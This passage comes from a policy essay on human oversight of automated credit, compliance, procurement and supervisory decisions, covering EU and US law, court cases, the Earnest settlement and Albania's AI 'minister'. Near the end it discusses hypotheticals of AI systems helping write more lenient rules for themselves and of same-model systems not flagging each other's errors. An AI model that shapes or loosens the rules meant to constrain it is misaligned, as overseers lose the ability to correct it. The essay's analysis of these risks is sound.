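These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for software that assesses people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). They cover the nurse's loan but not a loan to the cleaning firm, because the category includes only natural persons.

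According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. A lender could thus avoid the oversight duties for years by keeping an older model, though this may depend on whether quarterly refitting counts as a substantial modification.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, also relaxed a rule about staff skills. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support this understanding, because the stricter duty burdened small firms in particular. This rule is separate from the requirement to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems.

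From July 2027, Article 76 of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation (2024) will allow banks to make automated decisions about customers but require "meaningful human intervention" in some of them, to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These include decisions to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, and to raise or lower the level of checks on a customer. The customer will also be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

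The list includes decisions to accept customers as well as to refuse them, so a bank that opens thousands of accounts a day can't have its reviewers check only the refusals. The list less clearly covers the importer's payment, because it includes occasional transactions, which take place outside a continuing relationship, and the importer is an existing customer. If the bank closed the importer's account because of repeated alerts, the duty would clearly apply.

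The article doesn't define "meaningful", so a supervisor could read it as requiring a person with the time, information and power to reach a different decision, while a bank under pressure could read it as requiring only that someone click once for each customer.

### Green's objection and the reply

Some researchers think that requiring human oversight does harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Green also argued that a promise of human review makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency adopts software that it would otherwise have had to improve or reject. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can then blame the employee who approved the decision. After police in Detroit arrested an innocent man because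 of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the technology had not failed.

Sele and Chugunova's experiment supports part of this. Participants chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its recommendations, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. They were also more confident in their predictions when they could make adjustments, even though the adjustments made the predictions worse. The legal article *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also warns that weak oversight could leave the people affected worse off.

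Green also criticises official guidance that treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. Such guidance can push reviewers to disagree just to look independent. Suppose the software makes 200 errors in 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and reviewers reverse 200 decisions at random. On average they correct four errors and create 196 new ones, raising the total to 392. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would see 2%, the same rate that perfect reviewers would have produced.

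Green would keep human review, but an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

The best reply is that oversight can pass this test. The child-protection trial provides the kind of evidence Green asks for, and both it and the study of default judgments appeared after the survey. In both studies, people had enough information to disagree with the software for good reasons. Approval in advance also can't replace review of individual cases, because a committee that examines a model before its launch won't hear about the nurse's move between hospitals.

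That reply justifies human review only if someone has tested it, and the EU rules don't expressly require testing. It also doesn't help the analyst who has one minute per file. Management set that limit when it decided how many reviewers to hire, so if a listed person's payment goes through, the analyst may take the blame for an error that the staffing made likely. A bank could make this visible by recording with each approval how long the reviewer had the file open and what share of planted errors that reviewer has caught.

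## How applicants, courts and supervisors correct the criteria

If a bank's own reviewers miss a shift in the criteria, people outside the bank may still find it. A refused applicant can demand reasons but sees only a single decision. An attorney general can investigate the bank and read its internal messages. A banking supervisor can examine the bank's models and compare one bank with another.

### The reasons on an American refusal notice

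In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender to send a notice with the specific reasons whenever it turns someone down. An applicant in the nurse's position might get a notice giving "length of employment" as the reason. She could then tell the lender if it had recorded the wrong starting date, or wait four months until she had been in the job for a year. But the notice wouldn't show her that job tenure had counted for less in March.

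Even this depends on the lender giving the true reason. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student lender Earnest, describes how a lender can give the wrong one. Employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the facts that Earnest's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, so employees whose real reason was missing picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model produced nothing specific, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its result. Earnest denied the office's allegations.

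An applicant who is given a false reason may try to fix the wrong problem. A false reason also hides the actual criterion from anyone trying to learn from complaints. If a lender adds an input to its model but not to its menu of reasons, no applicant will dispute that input.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants more than a list of reasons. Article 22 bans decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. These rights already apply, whereas the AI Act's duties of human review have been postponed.

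When a bank bought an applicant's score from another company, it was unclear who owed the applicant an explanation. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

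In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain anything, and the bank could explain very little because it generally doesn't know how the agency reached the score.

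A bank that rents its scoring model from a vendor has the same difficulty. The ruling won't settle every such case, because a vendor that runs software on the bank's behalf may have a different legal role from a credit agency. A lender that combines a bought score with much other evidence could also argue that it doesn't draw strongly on the score.

### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet also told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

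An Austrian court found in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done its duty, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK then asked a court to enforce the ruling. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert thought the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

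The Court of Justice held that an applicant has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the profile behind the refusal differed from the one it had shown CK.

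For the nurse, such an explanation might be that the model estimated her risk of default at 10.9%, above the 10% limit, and would have estimated it at 4.7% if she had been in her job for over a year. She would learn which fact led to the refusal and how much it mattered, and she could argue that moving between hospitals doesn't make her a worse risk.

The court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. If the bank or its vendor claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or data protection authority, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. A judge can therefore check whether the bank's account is true even if the nurse cannot see the weights.

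### What one applicant cannot see

An explanation of the April refusal can be accurate and complete without mentioning March. To notice that the rule had changed, the nurse would need to compare herself with an identical applicant whom the bank approved a month earlier, and she is unlikely to know one. The expert's list of scores was meant to let CK check for consistency, but it covered only scores from the same calculation rule, so it would not have revealed a change of rule. A court can ask for more, including other applicants' data, but a judge has little reason to do so unless somebody already suspects a change.

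Correction through the courts is also slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. A bank that refits its model every quarter would have gone through about twenty versions in that time. CK's case was about a phone contract, which most people will not go to court over. She had a final judgment in her favour in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025.

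Applicants do bring evidence that a bank's loan records lack, because complaints come almost entirely from people it turned away. If the bank sorted complaints by reason for refusal and model version, it could trace a sudden rise in complaints about job tenure after April to the refitting. Neither judgment requires a bank to keep such a record. The GDPR also protects only natural persons, so the cleaning firm could not use it to demand an explanation of its rejected bid.

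### What investigators found at Earnest

An attorney general can demand documents that an applicant would not get. The Massachusetts attorney general's office investigated Earnest's lending and reached a settlement, which it announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). No court tested the allegations, and Earnest admitted none of them.

The first complaint concerned an input to Earnest's model for refinancing student loans. Until September 2017, part of an applicant's score depended on the average default rate among borrowers from the same college, so two people with the same income, debts and payment record could get different scores. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also had a rule of automatically refusing applicants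 who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before considering whether they could repay.

People at Earnest picked the college default rate and its weight because they expected the rate to predict defaults, and people also wrote the green-card rule, so little of this was drift. If the allegations are right, people chose bad criteria.

However, the office also described written rules that had little effect on what employees did. Earnest's policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters overrode the model at their own discretion. A policy document listed five pages of factors to consider without explaining how to weigh them. Another policy required employees to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending standards, but the officer never received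 a certificate.

The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. A model fitted this way learns what employees decided, which may be quite different from who repaid. It can then repeat the habits of a few underwriters after they have left.

### What Earnest had to change

Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and to stop using the college default rate and school rank in any model. It also had to drop the green-card rule, make sure no new model reproduced it, and have methods for checking that every reason on every refusal notice was accurate.

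The settlement's requirements for records and tests bear most directly on drift:

| What Earnest must do | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Record each model's data and parameters and the dates it was in use | Which version refused an applicant, and how it differed from the one before |
| Keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and the price | Whether another version would have decided differently |
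| Keep the repayment history of loans it makes | Whether the predictions were accurate for people it approved |
| Test for unfair results every year and after events such as a model update | Whether a new version treats a protected group worse |

With records like the first two, an investigator could find the nurse's April refusal, run the same application through the March version and see the difference. The test after an update is especially useful because it happens when the criteria may have changed and doesn't depend on anyone complaining. But it tests for discrimination, so it could miss a change that mainly hurt people who had recently switched jobs.

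These duties bind only Earnest, which must report on them every year for three years after its first report. Earnest settled almost eight years after it had removed the college default rate from its model. The attorney general may spend the settlement money on affected consumers but doesn't have to, so a borrower whom Earnest refused in 2016 may have received nothing.

### Supervision under the new model guidance

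Bank examiners inspect banks routinely, so they don't have to wait for a complaint or a suspicion. Since April 2026 they have worked from the new model-risk guidance from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced a 2011 text and still discusses how banks should test, validate and monitor models, but it applies to only some of the software that acts as a gatekeeper.

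The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The nurse's credit score fits this definition. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, so the guidance would not cover a bank's version of Earnest's green-card rule. It also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

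The agencies say that supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in technology made an approach that fits each bank's size and risks necessary. A practice that works at one bank may be wrong for another. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

This makes some sense. Detailed instructions for language models could be out of date within months, while a fixed rule at least doesn't change when new data arrive. A small bank could also spend a lot on validation reports that nobody reads. But banks have started using these systems before the agencies have decided what to ask of them. A fixed rule can also be wrong from its first day, as the Korean small-business program's rule was because it left out the independence requirement.

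According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks below the guidance's $30 billion threshold usually oversee models through their own risk management, unless they are heavily exposed to errors in those models. In 2025, the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

The FDIC says that non-compliance with the guidance "alone" will not draw supervisory criticism, and this applies to banks of any size. Banks must still operate safely and soundly and obey lending law, whatever software they use. An examiner can't object merely because a bank skipped the monitoring that the guidance recommends, but can object if a badly monitored model causes heavy losses or unlawful refusals.

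Supervisors may step in only after the damage becomes visible. Losses become visible quickly, but replacing a model with an equally accurate one causes no losses, so an examiner who waits for them will miss the change.

### The removal of the effects test

For almost fifty years, the effects test gave American lenders another reason to look at whom their models refused. Under this test, also called disparate impact, a lending practice could be illegal if it fell disproportionately on a protected group, such as women or a racial minority, even if the practice looked neutral and the lender meant no harm. The lender then had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. The test had been in Regulation B, which implements ECOA, since 1977.

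The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The regulation now provides that ECOA contains no such test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out that intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the use of a neutral-looking criterion as a deliberate stand-in for race or sex. The law firm also notes that the OCC had already dropped the concept from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

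This was an authorised change. The bureau published a proposal in November 2025, took comments and adopted a final rule largely as proposed. It received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Even if the change was unpopular or unwise, an accountable body decided on it and has to defend it in public. Anyone can also read the old sentence and the new one, which the nurse cannot do with the March and April weights.

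The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, presents the removal of disparate impact as a clarification of what the statute requires. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the bureau concluded that these words do not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). The bureau also noted that the Supreme Court has not held that every anti-discrimination law allows claims based on effects (Winthrop, *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*). Lenders and borrowers had relied on the old reading for decades, but the bureau gave more weight to the statute's wording.

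The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that reports from both houses of Congress show legislators wanted the effects test to apply to credit. They had in mind *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court accepted the test. Congress has since amended ECOA several times without restricting the test, and administrations of both parties have applied it. The NCLC also relies on a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed effects claims under the Fair Housing Act.

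The critics have the stronger argument on the history, but they are more vulnerable on the wording. The test in the 2015 decision is whether a statute's text "refers to the consequences of actions", and the bureau's main argument is that ECOA's text does not. The Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the bureau for that reason, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal news site.

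### The lawsuits so far

Two fair-lending nonprofits and two consultancies sued the bureau in Washington in May 2026. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they argue the bureau exceeded its authority and did not follow the required procedures. The plaintiffs also argue that the bureau's acting director did not lawfully hold the post. If a court agreed on the last point, the change would be harder to call authorised, because the official who approved it would have lacked the power to do so.

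The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, both sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of community developers brought a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. The NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them, and Rouzer (2026) announced the case for the NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

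Lenders therefore have to plan without knowing whether the test will return. A bank that stopped comparing its results for different groups in July 2026 might need those figures in a few years.

### How a model can shift against a group unnoticed

The effects test is mainly a rule against discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes it as a tool for weeding out unintended bias. Because it is based on results, it can also reveal drift that no other check would catch.

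Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier comparison of models A and B belong to a racial minority. Model A rejects everyone with less than a year in their job, and model B rejects everyone with high card balances.

| Time in job | Card balances | Minority applicants | Other applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a year | Low | 120 | 580 | Approves | Approves |
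| Under a year | Low | 10 | 90 | Refuses | Approves |
| Over a year | High | 40 | 60 | Approves | Refuses |
| Under a year | High | 30 | 70 | Refuses | Refuses |

Model A refuses 40 of the 200 minority applicants and 160 of the other 800, which is 20% of each group. Model B refuses 70 minority applicants, or 35%, and 130 others, or 16%. If the bank refitted its model and went from one like A to one like B, the refusal rate for minority applicants would rise by about three quarters.

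The bank's losses and the model's measured accuracy would stay the same, and the model would still use no forbidden input. A refused applicant would get a notice that correctly gave card balances as the reason, and a reviewer who opened the file would find no mistake. Nobody would have intended the change, and only a comparison of the two groups' results would reveal it.

Chance alone could hardly produce a gap this large. If the model treated both groups alike and refused 20% overall, the gap between their refusal rates would typically vary by about

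√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/200 + 1/800)) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The gap under model B is almost 19 points. A gap of 3 points would not stand out among 1,000 applicants, but with 10,000 applicants and the same proportions the typical variation falls to 1 point, and the bank would usually notice it. Small lenders will therefore miss small shifts even if they test.

Under the old Regulation B, the bank could have defended model B by showing that card balances predict default. A borrower's lawyer could have replied that model A predicts default equally well and refuses both groups at the same rate. The bank would have had trouble explaining why it needed model B. Under the new text, as the bureau reads ECOA, the borrower has no claim unless someone chose card balances to exclude the minority.

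Supporters of the removal could answer that lenders who fear such lawsuits will choose models for their group statistics rather than their accuracy. That is a real drawback when the fairer model predicts worse. In this example it predicts no worse, but the bank would learn that only by comparing the models.

A gap between groups doesn't by itself prove drift. The gap that Bhutta and colleagues calculated for mortgage software came largely from differences in credit scores and debts. To detect drift, a bank should check whether the gap changes from one version of the software to the next. A change in who applies may also change the gap, so the bank should run the same set of applications through both versions.

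Comparing protected groups also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Mortgage lenders collect this information, but other American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants about their race. They have to estimate it from names and addresses, which makes the comparison less accurate. A test of protected groups won't detect a shift against nurses, or against everyone who changed jobs last winter, unless those people are concentrated in one of the groups.

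### Where effects claims survive

The new rule still allows a bank to compare its results by group, but it removes one of the federal reasons to do so. Borrowers can still bring effects claims under the Fair Housing Act over mortgages and other loans secured on a home, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on such claims, but the NCLC argues that the claims would survive a repeal because they come from the statute.

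Credit cards, car loans and personal loans depend more on state law. The NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with unequal effects may still be illegal there, and in May 2026 Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law. Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest under its own consumer protection act, but several of the allegations relied on ECOA, and the state might now have to argue those differently.

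A borrower could also try an effects claim under ECOA itself, but would have to persuade a court that the bureau has misread the act. A lender that offers mortgages, or operates in New York or Massachusetts, still has good reason to test each new version of its model for unequal results. A lender that makes only personal loans in a state without such a law has much less reason to, and its applicants are the least likely to find out if the model starts to disadvantage them.

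## Who writes and revises the rules

People who object to the removal of the effects test know which bureau removed it, and some of them are suing the bureau. The first premise of the case for confidence is that, as in this case, people write the rules and have to answer for the results. Albania's plan to automate public tenders shows why the first part of that premise doesn't guarantee the second.

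### What Albania's virtual minister has decided

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an animated figure run by AI software. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had started in January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services.

Diella has no legal standing as a minister. The constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), and the president's decree did not list Diella among them. The decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning", and the Albanian Government repeats this in its own list of the cabinet. Formally, responsibility is unusually clear, because one elected politician answers for whatever the software does.

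So far Diella has done little that anyone would have to answer for. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that it was technically still a chatbot in February. In August, Rama still expected it to help evaluate tenders only later, and the government had not fully explained how it would do so, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

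In a later speech during talks on the next budget, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new procurement system. A virtual file would collect each firm's records from more than 40 public registers, and Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. The official account of the speech, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, adds that people will still make the decisions.

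By contrast, Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, which retells a New York Times article, says German foreign-policy experts believed the virtual ministry had already made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with Rama's own timetable, and none of these reports names a tender that Diella has decided.

### The charges against the agency that built it

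In December 2025 a court put the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a group that rigged the agency's tenders. The group allegedly used threats and violence to make competing firms withdraw their appeals, and prosecutors accuse several businessmen of helping with false invoices and sham bids, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

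No court has established any of this. IntelliNews reported that by August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two owners of technology companies, but none of the four had been indicted, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) covers the arrest later that month of a businessman whom prosecutors consider one of the leaders. The investigation was still going on in November, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026).

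If the allegations are true, an incorruptible scoring program would not have prevented much of the scheme. A program can rank only the bids it receives, and it can't reconsider a ranking when a frightened firm has withdrawn its appeal. Sham bids would also make tenders look more competitive by lowering the share of contracts with a single bidder. In the budget speech, Rama pointed out that this share was only 23% in Albania, compared with 32.3% in the European Union in 2025.

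A corrupt official can change the rules without touching the software. For example, the official who writes the conditions for a school-cleaning contract might raise the minimum turnover to a level that only a friend's firm reaches. The platform then applies the new minimum exactly. Because a person wrote the rule and the software follows it, comparing the software with the text will reveal nothing wrong. Someone must be able to demand the official's reasons to discover that the rule no longer serves the norm.

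Alfapress' *New York Times* summarises another worry from the New York Times article, that the makers of an AI minister could program it to ignore some evidence of corruption. Auditors could test for this by giving the program the records of tenders that courts have already found to be rigged. They would need access that nobody outside the government has had so far. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* reports that details of how the software will work are not public.

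The case can also be read more hopefully, because human prosecutors investigated the agency and an expert quoted by Alfapress noted that the government had not interfered. Whatever the courts decide, the two officials have to answer to someone outside their own agency. Rama's decree provides much less accountability, because it names who is responsible for Diella but gives no one the means to check its work.

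### Supervisors who use AI themselves

Banking supervisors have begun to automate too, though estimates of how many vary widely. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* reports that about three-quarters of 35 authorities used AI for supervision in 2026, up from 24% a year earlier. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 130 central banks and other regulators. Only 20% of them described their use as advanced, while 48% were still exploring AI or not using it. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, which studies supervisors' technology, found that just 2% had put generative AI into widespread use, according to S&P Global.

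These figures can all be right, because an authority where a few employees summarise reports with a chatbot counts as a user in the first survey but not in the last. Summarising was the most common use that Central Banking found.

How supervisors use the software matters more than how many have it. In *Starting with the basics*, Prenio (2025) surveyed 42 authorities for an institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Twelve already used generative AI in early 2025, and another 20 were experimenting with it or developing tools. Staff mostly used the tools already in operation to summarise documents and to draft inspection reports, letters to banks and documents setting out supervisory decisions. Nearly all the authorities with such a tool let supervisors choose whether to use it, and only one had made it a required step.

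Some newer tools go beyond drafting. One authority's program reads the compliance reports that payment companies submit each year and sorts the companies by how well they comply. Supervisors use the results to help decide which companies to examine next and which to take action against, so the program acts as a gatekeeper for supervision itself. If it wrongly rates a company as compliant, an examiner may not visit, much as no analyst sees a payment that scores just under the screening threshold.

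Another authority that Prenio describes is building a chatbot from its past rulings on disputes between banks and customers, so that similar cases get similar treatment. That is a good reason to build one, but if staff follow the chatbot and later add their new rulings to its files, each repetition of an early mistake will add another ruling that supports it.

Supervisors may also share blind spots with the banks they supervise. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 76% of financial firms and 48% of regulators used models from OpenAI. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that financial institutions may come to depend on too few AI suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*.

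Suppose a bank's language model misreads an exception in 20 of every 1,000 files. A supervisor whose own method catches three-quarters of these errors would miss five. A supervisor who runs the same model with similar instructions could miss all 20. This is only a possibility, because the survey doesn't show whether any supervisor and bank use the same model for the same task. It would help if the supervisor used a different model from the bank's, since the three that Huyut tested on sanctions alerts made different kinds of mistakes.

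The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 43% of regulators were concerned about this kind of concentration, compared with 28% of the industry. Fewer regulators than industry respondents were concerned about the loss of human oversight, at 42% compared with 60%.

### When a model drafts the rule

The same survey found regulators using AI in policymaking and rule-making as well as in supervision. Kolt cites press reports of a few governments going further. A Brazilian city used ChatGPT to draft a law about water meters in 2023. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to write national laws, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to write regulations. Only the Brazilian example is a finished law, so there is still little evidence that AI is changing the content of rules.

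A city council that reads a model's draft, argues about it and votes on it has made an authorised change, even though software wrote the first version. Politicians have always relied on staff and lobbyists for first drafts. If nobody reads the draft properly, the change is not authorised in this sense.

Suppose a procurement office asks a model to write new tender conditions for cleaning contracts. The draft requires bidders to submit three years of accounts, perhaps because most tender conditions in the model's training data did. An official signs the forty-page document without noticing the clause, and firms less than three years old can no longer bid.

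Her signature makes her legally responsible. But when the firm asks why the city shuts out new businesses, she has no reason to give, just as the bank had none for the April applicant after its model drifted. This is also drift, because no accountable person decided to exclude new firms. An auditor can find drift in a retrained model by comparing its decisions with the written rule, which stays the same. This drift is harder to find because the written rule has changed too, and the decisions match it.

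Many real cases will fall between these two. An official may read every clause and still accept wording she would never have chosen. After Portuguese funding reviewers started using a language model, their summaries became almost identical to the model's, although the reviewers remained free to write what they liked. A simple way to check whether the official has adopted a rule as her own is to ask her to explain an unusual clause without consulting the model.

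Heavy workloads push officials to read less. The bureau that removed the effects test received about 64,500 comments. At one minute per comment, one person would need about 1,075 hours, or 27 working weeks, to read them all. An agency that has a model summarise the comments saves most of that time, but its officials then know the public's objections only from the summaries.

### The circularity argument

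Kolt generalizes from these developments. Lawrence Lessig, who wrote about regulating the early internet, described law as a way of taming code. Proposals to make AI obey the law rest on a similar idea and assume that the law is independent of the software it is supposed to control. Once AI helps to draft the laws, interpret them and decide whom to enforce them against, the law can change along with the AI it was meant to constrain. Kolt calls this approach "dizzyingly circular".

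This could happen without any bad intent. Suppose a supervisor's guidance lets lenders treat less than six months in a job as short tenure. Each year, the lenders' models redraft the banks' internal policies from the guidance and add half a month as a safety margin. The supervisor's model then revises the guidance to match what most lenders do. After five rounds the limit is eight and a half months, and the nurse's eight months in her job count as short tenure, even though nobody decided that eight months was too short.

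Now suppose the supervisor gives lenders' practice only half the weight and bases the other half on repayment records, which show that six months is the right limit. The guidance, *g*, then settles where

*g* = ½ × (*g* + 0.5) + ½ × 6, so *g* = 6.5.

The guidance never passes six and a half months, the lenders' own policies never pass seven, and the nurse stays above the limit. A partial link to evidence from outside the loop is enough to stop the movement. To come from outside the loop, the evidence would have to include trial loans to people with short tenure.

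Kolt also considers worse cases. In one, an AI system that takes part in online transactions helps write the rules for them and could make those rules more lenient. In another, a system that drafts laws and one that helps judges apply them run on the same underlying model, so the second would be unlikely to flag the first's odd assumptions. A mild example of AI helping to write its own rules already exists. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which guides their behaviour, credits "several Claude models" alongside five employees, and the models often supplied the first draft.

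Much of this is familiar from the history of companies. Kolt concedes that the law has dealt for centuries with organisations more powerful than any individual, and that these organisations have influenced the laws that bind them. Kolt describes the law's record in handling them as mixed. Legal scholars have long studied how regulators come to serve the firms they regulate, and how those firms' practices shape what the law means.

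That history weakens the claim that circularity makes control impossible, since corporate lobbying has not made company law worthless. It is less reassuring about speed, because lobbyists need years to change a statute, while Kolt warns that AI could produce new rules faster than people can find out what the law is. If a rule changes again before the nurse has finished reading it, she can't use it to check a bank's decision.

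### Whether elected bodies can reset the criteria

People still have final authority over the rules. A parliament can forbid lenders to consider job tenure, whatever their models have learned, and Congress could restore the effects test with one sentence of legislation. A court can overturn a regulation that an agency adopted without reading it. Voters can remove a government that uses a virtual minister to avoid responsibility. None of them needs the consent of a bank, a vendor or a model, so they can always break the circle that Kolt describes. This is the best answer to the circularity argument, and for now it seems correct as a matter of legal power.

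It is less secure in practice. According to Kolt, some American federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions, and not all of them do so openly. The judges still sign the opinions, as the procurement official signed the tender conditions. Legal scholars are also debating AI's effect on institutions in general. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey wrote an essay titled *How AI Destroys Institutions*, and Andrew Perlman published a response in February 2026.

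*Gradual Disempowerment* warned that formal powers can survive after people lose the ability to use them. Sahoo (2026) extends this warning in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, arguing that institutions hand over more decisions because they treat human deliberation as slow and costly. Officials then lose the expertise to challenge the results, which makes the next handover look even more sensible. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions.

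Those numbers deserve little weight because they come from equations that Sahoo chose for a future with far more capable AI, not from observing any institution. But the mechanism is plausible. Sahoo would reserve some important decisions for people because they lose the ability to deliberate when they don't use it. As a similar, modest precaution, a supervisor could have its examiners assess a few banks each year without AI, so they can still tell when the software is wrong.

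Even a legislature that has kept all its skills needs to know what to correct. To change how banks treat people like the nurse, legislators would have to learn that banks count short job tenure heavily, when they began to do so, how many applicants lost loans as a result, and whether those applicants would have repaid. Refusal notices show that tenure counts heavily, but each notice covers only one applicant. A bank can find out when the change happened and how many applicants it affected by running its old and new models on the same applications. Finding out whether those applicants would have repaid requires making trial loans.

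A legislature would normally rely on supervisors to collect such facts, but most supervisors don't collect even simpler ones. Only 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on how widely the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. An examiner can still learn a lot about one bank by inspecting it, but a change that affects a hundred lenders may look like an ordinary decision at each one.

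The legislature would also have to check whether its correction worked. Suppose it bans job tenure as an input, and a bank that used to refuse 200 of every 1,000 applicants for short tenure refits its model without it. The new model relies on how long applicants have lived at their current address, because people often move when they change jobs. It again refuses 200 applicants, including 120 the ban was meant to help. Since the bank has removed job tenure from its inputs as the law requires, the legislature would discover the problem only by checking who is still being refused.
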